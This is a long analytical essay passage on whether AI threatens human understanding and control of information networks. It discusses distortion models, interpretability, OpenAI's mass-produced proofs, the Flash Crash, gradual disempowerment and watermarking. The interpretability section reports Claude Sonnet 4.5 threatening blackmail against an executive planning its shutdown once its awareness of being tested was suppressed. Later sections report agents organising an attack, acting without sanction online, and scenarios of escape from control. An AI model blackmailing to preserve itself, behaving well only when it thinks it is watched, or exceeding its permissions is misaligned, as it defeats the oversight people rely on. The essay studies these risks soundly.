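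In the example, m is 0.64 and b is 0.40. Their sum is 1.04, so the network is unstable. Distortions eventually grow by about 2.3 per cent a round and double in roughly 31 rounds. If g is 0.9 instead, doubling takes about 80 rounds, so greater reliance on older data slows growth without stopping it. A filter that removes more than 10 per cent of AI distortion brings the sum below 1 and makes the network stable.

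Bos and Bosi conclude that regulators should filter AI output before it spreads, and that fact-checking by users is not enough once distortions have entered the loop. Their equations support filtering less clearly, because in the same example, raising d from 20 to just over 23 per cent also restores stability without a filter.

A more serious difficulty appears when the sum is written differently:

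m + b = (1 − u) × [(1 − d) × a] + u × [(1 − d) × (1 − k)].

This is a weighted average of two numbers. The first, (1 − d) × a, is the value of m + b in a network without AI. The second is always below 1, because d is greater than 0. If a network is stable without AI, both numbers are below 1, so their average is too, and adding AI can't destabilise the network.

In the example, the network would be unstable without AI, because its sum would be 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. Adding AI makes it less unstable. If AI supplied more than about 58 per cent of people's information, the network would become stable even without a filter.

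This follows from the paper's propositions. Under Proposition 1, which holds AI distortion constant, people's distortions stay bounded if a × (1 − d) × (1 − u) is below 1, a condition that becomes easier to meet as AI's share rises. Corollary 1 is consistent with this, although it states that the minimum filter strength rises with AI's share when a network is stable without AI. In that case, the formula's values rise but stay negative. With a = 1.1 and d = 0.2, it gives −40 per cent when AI supplies half of people's information and −27 per cent when it supplies nine-tenths. Bos and Bosi treat negative values as zero, so no filter is needed. In the unstable example, the required filter falls from 27.5 per cent to 10 per cent as AI's share rises from 40 to 50 per cent.

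The result depends on the model's assumptions that AI content replaces part of what people would otherwise hear from each other, and that only the human part is multiplied by the amplification factor a. The second assumption is odd, because Bos and Bosi define amplification to include ranking algorithms and viral sharing, which also spread machine-written posts. If AI content added to human conversation instead of replacing part of it, or if platforms amplified it more than human posts, it could destabilise a stable network.

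Even in a stable network, an AI that keeps making new errors does lasting harm. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, people's distortion settles at a steady level of b × q / (1 − m). With a = 1.1, d = 0.2 and no filter, that level is 54 per cent of the AI's own distortion when AI supplies a fifth of people's information, and 78 per cent when it supplies four-fifths.

Later in the paper, Bos and Bosi also describe how AI could cause real instability if people put less effort into checking as AI becomes more common or less accurate, which lowers d. For example, a network with a = 1.2 and d = 0.2 has a sum of 0.96 without AI, just within the stable range. If AI supplies half of people's information and they check as much as before, the sum falls to 0.88. But if d drops to 0.05, the sum rises to about 1.05 and distortions begin to grow. The tipping point is about d = 0.09.

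The equations are approximations that hold only for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show when errors start to grow but not how large they would become. Bos and Bosi don't estimate any of the values from data. The most useful value to measure would be d, particularly whether people check less as they rely more on AI. The Pew Research Center's data on Google's AI summaries suggest that people already rarely check, though the data don't show how much they checked before.

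## What it would mean to lose understanding

Harari warns of forces that people can no longer comprehend, but his warning does not distinguish between kinds of understanding. People may not understand what a message says, why a system produced it, or how the whole network behaves, or they may not know whether the content is true. Someone who doesn't check a chatbot's answer, for example, may still understand every word of it without knowing whether it is true.

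Each of these can fail while the other three stay intact. The cases below are illustrative and return to the warehouse fire.

| What people fail to understand | Case | What they still understand |
|---|---|---|
| What a message says | Two programs exchange notes about the fire in a code that the editor who runs them cannot read. | She knows which rule triggers each note and that no other machine takes part. A fire officer who reads the code tells her that the notes are accurate. |
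| Why a system produced it | A recommender system puts the fire service's statement at the top of one user's feed. No engineer can say why the model expects her to reply to it. | The statement is clear and accurate, and it spreads across the platform much as everyone expected. |
| How the whole network behaves | A hundred agents each advise their customers to avoid Harbour Road and take Mill Lane, which then jams. | Each message is clear and was true when the agent sent it. Each operator knows which instruction produced it. |
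| Whether the content is true | A simple program copies "Fire at 12 Harbour Road" from the emergency log to one web page. Nobody knows whether the caller gave the right number. | The sentence is plain, and everyone knows where it came from and where it went. |

Harari's claim is mainly about causes and the behaviour of the network. Most machine-written text is easy to read, and people had trouble telling true reports from false ones long before computers. Machines may make that trouble worse even if no single machine goes wrong. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class this as a systemic risk, one that emerges from interactions among many systems and people.

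### Why a process can be opaque

A system is opaque when people cannot trace why it produced a given output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined the idea precisely in a 2009 article on computer simulation. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to trust its result. He called it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

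A process can be essentially opaque just because it is long. A schoolchild could check any single step of a language model's computation, but a typical model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per internal number to produce one piece of text. If a model has 100 billion of these numbers, a person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to reproduce a single piece.

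People can understand a long computation, in the everyday sense, without following every step if a short description covers all the steps. An accountant knows what a spreadsheet is doing when it adds up a million rows because "add up the column" describes the whole process. Language models lack such a description, because the numbers inside them come from training and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

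In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three reasons an algorithm can be opaque. A company may keep it secret, people may lack the skill to read its code, or it may be so large and complex, and so unlike human reasoning, that even experts with full access cannot explain its results.

Secrecy, users' limited technical knowledge, and the model's scale and complexity all make X's ranking system hard to understand. Publishing the code removed much of the secrecy, but many users misread it, and even X's engineers cannot fully explain what the ranking model has learned. Disclosure and teaching can't solve this last problem, so researchers have to develop new ways of examining models.

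### What was opaque about AlphaGo's move 37

Harari's best-known example of opacity comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals would hardly ever play, and commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1. In *Nexus*, Harari treats the move as an emblem of AI because it was alien to human tradition and because even AlphaGo's makers could not explain how the program arrived at it.

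People understood much about the move. Anyone could see where the stone went, and the rules of Go defined winning. DeepMind had designed the procedure that chose it. One neural network (a trained model made up of layers of simple calculations) proposed promising moves, another estimated the chance of winning from each position, and a search program explored many possible continuations. DeepMind also knew how unusual the move was, because the network trained on human games gave it a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but the search favoured it.

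DeepMind could not explain AlphaGo's choice of move in the terms that Go players use. The networks' estimates came from millions of internal numbers, and nobody could translate these into ideas such as territory or weak groups. Players later worked out why the move was good, but this does not explain how AlphaGo found it.

The lack of an explanation did little harm in Go because each game produces a winner within hours, so people could judge AlphaGo by its results. A news feed produces no such clear result, so people need an explanation more when they want to know whether it serves its readers well.

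### How far researchers can read a model

Researchers can now read part of what happens inside a language model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a new method for doing this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers, h, holds the results so far. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes in h alter the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged these effects over a thousand sample texts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. They then calculate

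word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

Here J × h estimates what the current activity tends to contribute to the final layer, and norm rescales the result. W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores, and softmax converts those scores to probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the current activity tends to make the model produce sooner or later, even if they never appear in this text. This method is called the Jacobian lens.

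Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also tested whether these words play a part in the model's calculation. In one example, Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Partway through the layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, which showed that its answer depended on this intermediate step.

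According to Anthropic, the patterns the lens reads represent a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's activity. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The language it continued in must have depended on activity outside the patterns they had changed.

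The method has other gaps. It finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The researchers also do not know what determines which concepts appear.

Even so, the lens can reveal causes that a model's text does not. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. But a model can reach a result through steps it never writes down. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and came across material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on signs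 that the scenario was staged, which nobody could have learned from the behaviour alone.

Anthropic studied its own models and chose which examples to present. But it invited outside experts to comment, and it reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose internal numbers are public. *J-Space* (2026), a more sceptical article on Hugging Face, notes that researchers have announced several times before that they can read a model's mind. The experiments with swapped patterns are strong evidence about particular answers, but they fall far short of fully explaining why a model wrote one paragraph rather than another.

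### More text than people can read

Even if every output came with a perfect explanation, there would be far too many outputs for people to examine. If a model writes 50 tokens (the pieces of text it predicts) a second, at about three-quarters of a word per token, it produces about 2,250 words a minute. A person reads about 240 words a minute, so keeping up with one such model would take about nine people. Keeping up with 30,000 agents writing at this speed would take about 280,000 people reading around the clock, or nearly 1.2 million working 40 hours a week.

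In practice, agents spend much of their time waiting for websites and other programs. If they wrote only a tenth of the time, 28,000 people reading constantly could keep up, but that is still more than any company could plausibly employ to do this.

Supervisors can learn what is typical by reading a random sample of messages. If they read 300 and find no threats, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 messages contain a threat. Random samples are much less useful for finding rare events. If a single message among a million starts an attack, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including it.

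Supervisors can also have programs search for suspicious messages, or have other language models summarise the traffic. They then depend on tools that they may understand no better than the models that wrote the messages. Reading the messages would also fail to reveal some influences, such as the traits that models passed to other models through lists of numbers.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

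Mathematics is a good test of whether people can do without reading, because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

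*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, and special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step. If each problem has one main result, about 216 results have no such proof and depend on human readers to check them.

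Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still check that this statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formal statement can look right but mean something else. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

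A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying article is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of the statement and asked for a version in Lean. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of those in the written proof.

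They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September OpenAI had announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The company published the proof as an article and in Lean. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That may be true of the theorem, but the certification doesn't cover the article. At one step, the article claims a bound that requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and uses a different argument.

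Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the article is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So mathematicians can be confident in the theorem before anyone has confirmed its written explanation.

### What mathematicians have found since

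OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

A late November report, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), still mentions only three withdrawals. That could mean most of the proofs are sound, or that few people have worked through them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about those without a Lean proof.

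Readers disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other mathematicians. In an article reprinted by Information Age as *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

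Understanding a proof can take much longer than producing one. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single proof found by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI then published a proof of the same conjecture, and four hours later Kogler posted his own paper, which he considers much better than OpenAI's. At that pace, one pair of mathematicians would need almost six years for the 216 results without a Lean proof. Many pairs could share the work, but only a few specialists can follow any given paper.

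Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine said amateurs have used his method with AI models to get results they do not understand. More than twenty winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have signed a statement that warns against solutions cut off from human understanding. Others welcome the new results. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the October release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics.

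The proofs were already difficult to read, and OpenAI has since withheld one. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists examines it. The day before, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had warned AI companies against choosing in advance who sees their results. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* lists unequal access and biased selection among the group's reasons.

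Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. No program can confirm a news report by checking its logic, because the facts lie outside the text. To judge most of what circulates in an information network, people therefore need to understand where it came from.

### Nobody understands markets either

People have long depended on networks that nobody understands as a whole. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains why this can work. Useful knowledge, such as which ship has empty space or which machine is idle, is scattered among many people, and no central planner could collect it all. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Large bureaucracies also produce decisions that no single official could trace through every office. Societies benefit from both markets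 and bureaucracies, so a network of machines that nobody fully understands might be no cause for alarm.

Someone who shares Harari's concern can reply that markets and bureaucracies are made up of people who can each explain their part. An investigator can ask the manufacturer why he bought less tin and the mine's owner why it closed. If the warehouse story spread by the automatic route, nobody could say why an agent chose a particular sentence or why a recommender system showed it to a particular reader.

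The reply is strongest for explaining why something happened and much weaker for predicting how the whole network will behave. In a bank run, each depositor can explain that he withdrew his money because others were withdrawing theirs, and the bank still fails even though none of them wanted it to.

People's explanations are also less reliable than the reply assumes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

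In one respect a model is easier to investigate than a person. Researchers can run it again on the same input, change a single internal pattern and see whether the answer changes, as they did with the spider. They can't repeat a clerk's decision in this way. But these tests require access to the model, which outsiders rarely have. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it could not run the main model involved and had to work from records. An investigator in that position can't question a person or test the model, so the reply applies most strongly to models that companies keep closed.

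## What it would mean to lose control

Human control of an AI system means that people can steer it, stop it, correct its errors and say who is responsible for what it does. Losing control is a different danger from losing understanding. A user can switch off a chatbot that nobody can explain, for example, and an engineer may be unable to stop a program despite understanding it perfectly.

In a hypothetical case, the editor of an automated news page discovers that her agent's story about a warehouse fire names the wrong street, but other agents have already rewritten the story.

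| Ability | Test | What the editor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Steer | Does the system behave differently when people change its instructions? | She tells her agent to check addresses against the fire service's statement, and its next stories are right. |
| Stop | Can someone halt the system before it does more harm? | She can switch off her own agent, but not the agents that are rewriting its story. |
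| Correct | Can someone repair the error and its effects? | She can correct her page, but not the copies, archives and models that contain the error. |
| Assign responsibility | Is there a person who could have prevented the harm and must answer for it? | She answers for her page. Nobody chose the wording of the copies, and some of their operators are anonymous. |

The editor has good control of her own agent and almost none of the network it belongs to.

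Many warnings about losing control of AI never define control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some action, so nobody controls the sunrise. They list four conditions:

- People can set goals and change them.
- They have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
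- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system work towards compatible goals.

These conditions explain why someone may lack one of the four abilities. The editor can't correct a copy of her story, for example, if she has no means of finding it.

People can lose control under this definition without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention research journals swamped with fake submissions. The editors can no longer reliably pick out sound papers, even though no AI runs the journal. Control also depends on the person and their goal. X's engineers can change how much a reply counts in everyone's feed, while a user who wants a calmer feed has far less influence over it.

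Some social theorists deny that anyone controls a large social system, because outsiders can only disturb it and watch how it responds. Chin and colleagues answer that people have imperfect control if they understand those responses well enough to bring about the results they want. An information network can therefore be partly under control even if nobody directs it.

Their definition mostly leaves out responsibility, which is central to research on "meaningful human control", a term from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this as control that responds to people's reasons and not merely to their signals. A feed responds only to signals if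 it shows more provocative posts because users reply to them in anger. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh fails this condition as long as its operator stays anonymous.

### Control without understanding, and the reverse

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread faster than he expected and soon overloaded thousands of machines. Morris knew how the program worked and how to kill it. He and a friend anonymously sent out instructions, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. Although Morris had been unable to stop the program, a court later held him responsible and convicted him.

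People can control something without fully understanding it. Scientists still can't fully explain how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, yet an anaesthetist can deepen it, lighten it and end it. Similarly, a platform can switch every user to a newest-first feed without knowing why its model predicted that a particular person would like a particular post.

People who want to stop a system must understand enough to know when to act. An anaesthetist, for example, watches the patient's breathing and blood pressure throughout an operation and changes the dose within seconds if they fall.

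### Wiener's argument from speed

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw a problem here long before modern AI. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that people can always overrule a machine because people made it. His argument has four steps:

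1. A machine can work much faster than a person even if it is no more intelligent.
2. People may therefore understand how it did a task only long after it has finished.
3. To prevent harm, people need to know what the machine is doing as well as having the power to stop it.
4. If the information comes too late, so does the decision to stop.

Wiener accepted that people could criticise machines, but warned that "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because the body sends no information about its position.

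He also described a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The argument applies whenever harm builds up faster than people notice it and respond, even if, as in this factory, nothing moves too fast to see.

A simple formula expresses this:

harm before the stop = r × t,

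where r is the harm done per second and t is the number of seconds people need to notice, decide and act. Suppose that a faulty agent posts one false message a second and its operator needs ten minutes to stop it. It will have posted 600. A limit of one message a minute would reduce this to ten with the same slow operator.

Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine in time, they must make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. He gave less attention to the possibility of building a second machine to stop the first.

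### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Events in American financial markets on 6 May 2010 tested both ideas. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of American shares and trades on a single electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. The table gives the sequence of events in New York time, mostly from the official report as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

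| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls rapidly. |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting orders to buy have shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's software pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
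| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back almost to its level before the fall. |

The fund had set its program to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When other traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, they added to the volume, so under the rule the program had to sell even faster.

The last part of the fall was too quick for anyone to interrupt. According to an account published by the SEC, the American stock market regulator, the price dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1 per cent, in about half a second. The final 6 points took five milliseconds, whereas a person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light.

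The exchange had prepared for this with a program called Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price and set off the next order. Stop Logic halted trading if such a chain would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through. An auction then set a new starting price.

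The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall. SEC (2010) slides from a meeting later that month also date the start of the rebound to the pause. According to CME Group, the E-mini and a similar investment on the stock market had fallen almost together until the pause, when the E-mini stopped falling. The stock market had no such pause and kept falling steeply. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

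CME Group had an interest in praising its own software, and one event can't show what would have happened without it. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling while the price recovered. This fits the explanation that the pause gave buyers time to return.

The crash only partly supports Wiener's argument. No one could have reacted in the last half-second, but the fund's staff had 13 minutes to stop their program, and they could have set a price limit from the start. Researchers also disagree about the fast automatic traders. In an early version of their paper, Kirilenko and his co-authors concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. In the published version, they emphasise that the traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell.

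The pause worked long before anyone understood the crash. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the regulators' full findings to 30 September, almost five months later. The exchanges also corrected much of the damage by cancelling the trades at the most extreme prices. A pause that people design in advance can therefore make up for their slowness, even in a system they can't yet explain.

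### A brake for an open information network

Trading in the E-mini was unusually easy to stop because it all took place on one exchange, a single number showed that something was wrong, and a five-second delay did traders little harm. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses across all markets, because a pause in one market does not stop trading in others.

An open information network has no central exchange and no price, so the nearest equivalent to Stop Logic is a limit on how fast messages can spread. In April 2020 WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, began letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. The company reported that such forwards fell by 70 per cent. Moltbook's limits on posting also changed agents' behaviour immediately.

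Limits like these work without anyone judging whether a message is true, so they also delay accurate warnings. If the burning warehouse contained toxic chemicals, people nearby would need the news immediately. A filter like the one in Bos and Bosi's model would avoid this delay only if it could tell distortions from facts.

A company that runs agents can stop them at the source, for example with an automatic halt when an agent contacts an address outside its test. OpenAI needed such a halt when its agents organised an attack through their message board, because staff discovered the attack only days later. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents under test had taken unsanctioned actions online. But no company can halt every agent. Shambaugh's attacker switched between models from several companies, and an agent can run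 an openly available model on its owner's computer without relying on any company.

### Sudden loss and slow loss

Most warnings about losing control describe a sudden loss. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews scenarios in which AI systems seek power and use skills such as deception, programming and long-term planning to escape human control. People could try to stop such systems with brakes that the systems could not disable.

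*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of control that could happen without an AI rebellion or a sudden leap in AI ability. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work and thought. This dependence may matter even more than deliberate influence such as voting, and it would disappear if machines took over that work.

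Their argument about culture, which bears most directly on information networks, runs as follows:

1. Culture consists of ideas, practices, stories and beliefs that compete to spread.
2. Until now, all of them have needed people to copy them. Useful ones often spread because they helped their communities to flourish. Harmful ones spread too, but those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them.
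3. Earlier technologies changed how culture spread, but people remained indispensable. AI could gradually replace them in creating, choosing and passing on culture.
4. People have good reasons to let this happen. AI is cheap and adapts to each user, and AI companions offer a patience that few people can match. As more of culture passes through AI, avoiding it becomes costly.
5. Ideas can then spread because machines handle them easily, whether or not they help people. They may also change too fast for societies to learn which ones are dangerous.
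6. People lose their influence over culture, and an ideology hostile to people could survive because it no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the behaviour had spread from one model to others partly because people found it fascinating.

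"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture thrives but becomes marginal. The paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can neither understand the culture around them nor benefit from it.

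Much of the argument depends on the second step, which is hard to test. Harmful beliefs have lasted for centuries without destroying the communities that held them, as the early modern witch hunts show, so dependence on people may never have given much protection. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the protection was imperfect but claim that it set an outer limit on harm, which could matter even if societies rarely reached that limit.

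Governments might not keep culture under human control. If machines do most of the work, states would raise most of their taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to citizens. A state with the power to regulate AI-made culture would also have more power over what its citizens think.

A single person can also lose control slowly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses a system that can only give advice. The system's influence grows as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. A safety test before launch may correctly show that no single answer can do much harm, but the user's trust keeps growing after launch, and the possible harm grows with it. There is no point at which a brake like Stop Logic would obviously apply.

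### Replies to the slow-loss argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes published online, accepts that AI may produce most culture but argues that people will still control demand. Even without wages, people who own capital would have far more money to spend than machines. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly, and others would copy those whose choices help them flourish.

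This reply assumes that the market responds to what people want on reflection, which X's feed did not do when it rewarded angry responses. It also concedes that only a small fraction of people may own much capital, in which case culture could keep serving human demand while most people had little say in it.

The same notes argue that the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would not lose control if they had aligned AI, meaning systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them. Only a few dozen people would need to coordinate, and truthful assistants would warn them of the danger. On this view, a small group is more likely to gain power over everyone else. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power despite aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess, but there is a real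 gap in the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, who say much more about how ordinary citizens lose influence than about how their rulers would.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that technical success doesn't settle whom the AI serves. Companies and governments will build it, and by then weaker AI may already have changed their incentives. In the discussion below *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a defender of the original paper adds that even if everyone had a loyal AI representative, those representatives might fail to solve problems that require collective action. For instance, each newspaper may prefer a world with human reporters but still replace its own with AI because its competitors do.

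Others expect economic growth to make the problem harmless, since people could live well on a small share of a vast economy. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that growth gives an AI indifferent to people no reason to leave them that share. In its model, cooperation protects people only while the AI's dependence on them and what it would lose in a conflict together exceed the share they need. The model applies to AI systems that want resources for themselves, but the slow-loss argument doesn't require AI systems to want this.

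Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows the process down. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society is unlikely to slide into disaster without serious conflict.

Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop rule and the Fields Medal winners' statement are small signs of such resistance. They make a smooth, unnoticed decline less plausible, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to penalise those who refuse to use AI, and a volunteer project like Matplotlib can ignore that pressure more easily than a company.

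*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the slow pace also gives people time to study the problem and respond. But they need a way to measure how far machines have replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of widely consumed content that people create, which requires telling human work from machine work.

### Watermarks

Developers can make machine-written text easier to recognise by giving it a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. A detector can then check for that pattern instead of inferring from the style whether a machine wrote the text.

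John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a well-known method for watermarking AI-generated text in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to choose part of the vocabulary, then makes the chosen tokens slightly more probable. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can reconstruct the lists of chosen tokens and count how many tokens in the text are on them.

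Suppose that the marked list always covers a share c of the vocabulary. In a text of T tokens without a watermark, about cT will fall on the list by chance. If G tokens actually do, the score is

z = (G − cT) / √(Tc(1 − c)).

The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. If 130 of 200 tokens are on lists that cover half the vocabulary, then z = (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 texts without a watermark would score that high.

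Short texts are much harder to judge. In a 25-token post, the same 65 per cent share gives a score of only 1.5, which about 1 in 15 unmarked posts would reach. Rewriting also weakens the pattern. If it leaves half of the 200 tokens with no bias towards the list, the expected count falls to 115 and the score to 2.1. The text would have to be four times as long to bring the score back to 4.2.

Experiments have produced similar results. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text. The detector could still recognise the watermark, but it needed about 800 tokens on average, at a setting that allows one false alarm in 100,000. A watermark can therefore survive paraphrasing in a long article but is of little use for a typical social media post. It is also weak in passages where the model has little choice of words, such as addresses and quotations.

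Only the model's developer, or a company that runs the model for others, can add this kind of watermark. Google uses one called SynthID and tested it on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot without finding a loss of quality. Anyone who runs an openly available model can leave the watermark out. Like a detector's score, a watermark shows that a model chose the words, but not whether a person checked them before publication.

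### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement about where a file came from. Under Content Credentials, the main industry standard, a camera or image generator attaches a record of how it made the file, adds a digital fingerprint of the content to that record, and signs it with a secret key. Editing software can add further entries. A viewer's program then checks the signature and fingerprint, and can detect whether anyone has changed the file or the record since the last signature.

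A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. A photographer can take an authenticated picture of a staged scene. A missing record proves nothing, because most files never had one and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Plain text is especially difficult to authenticate because people copy the words without the file that contains them.

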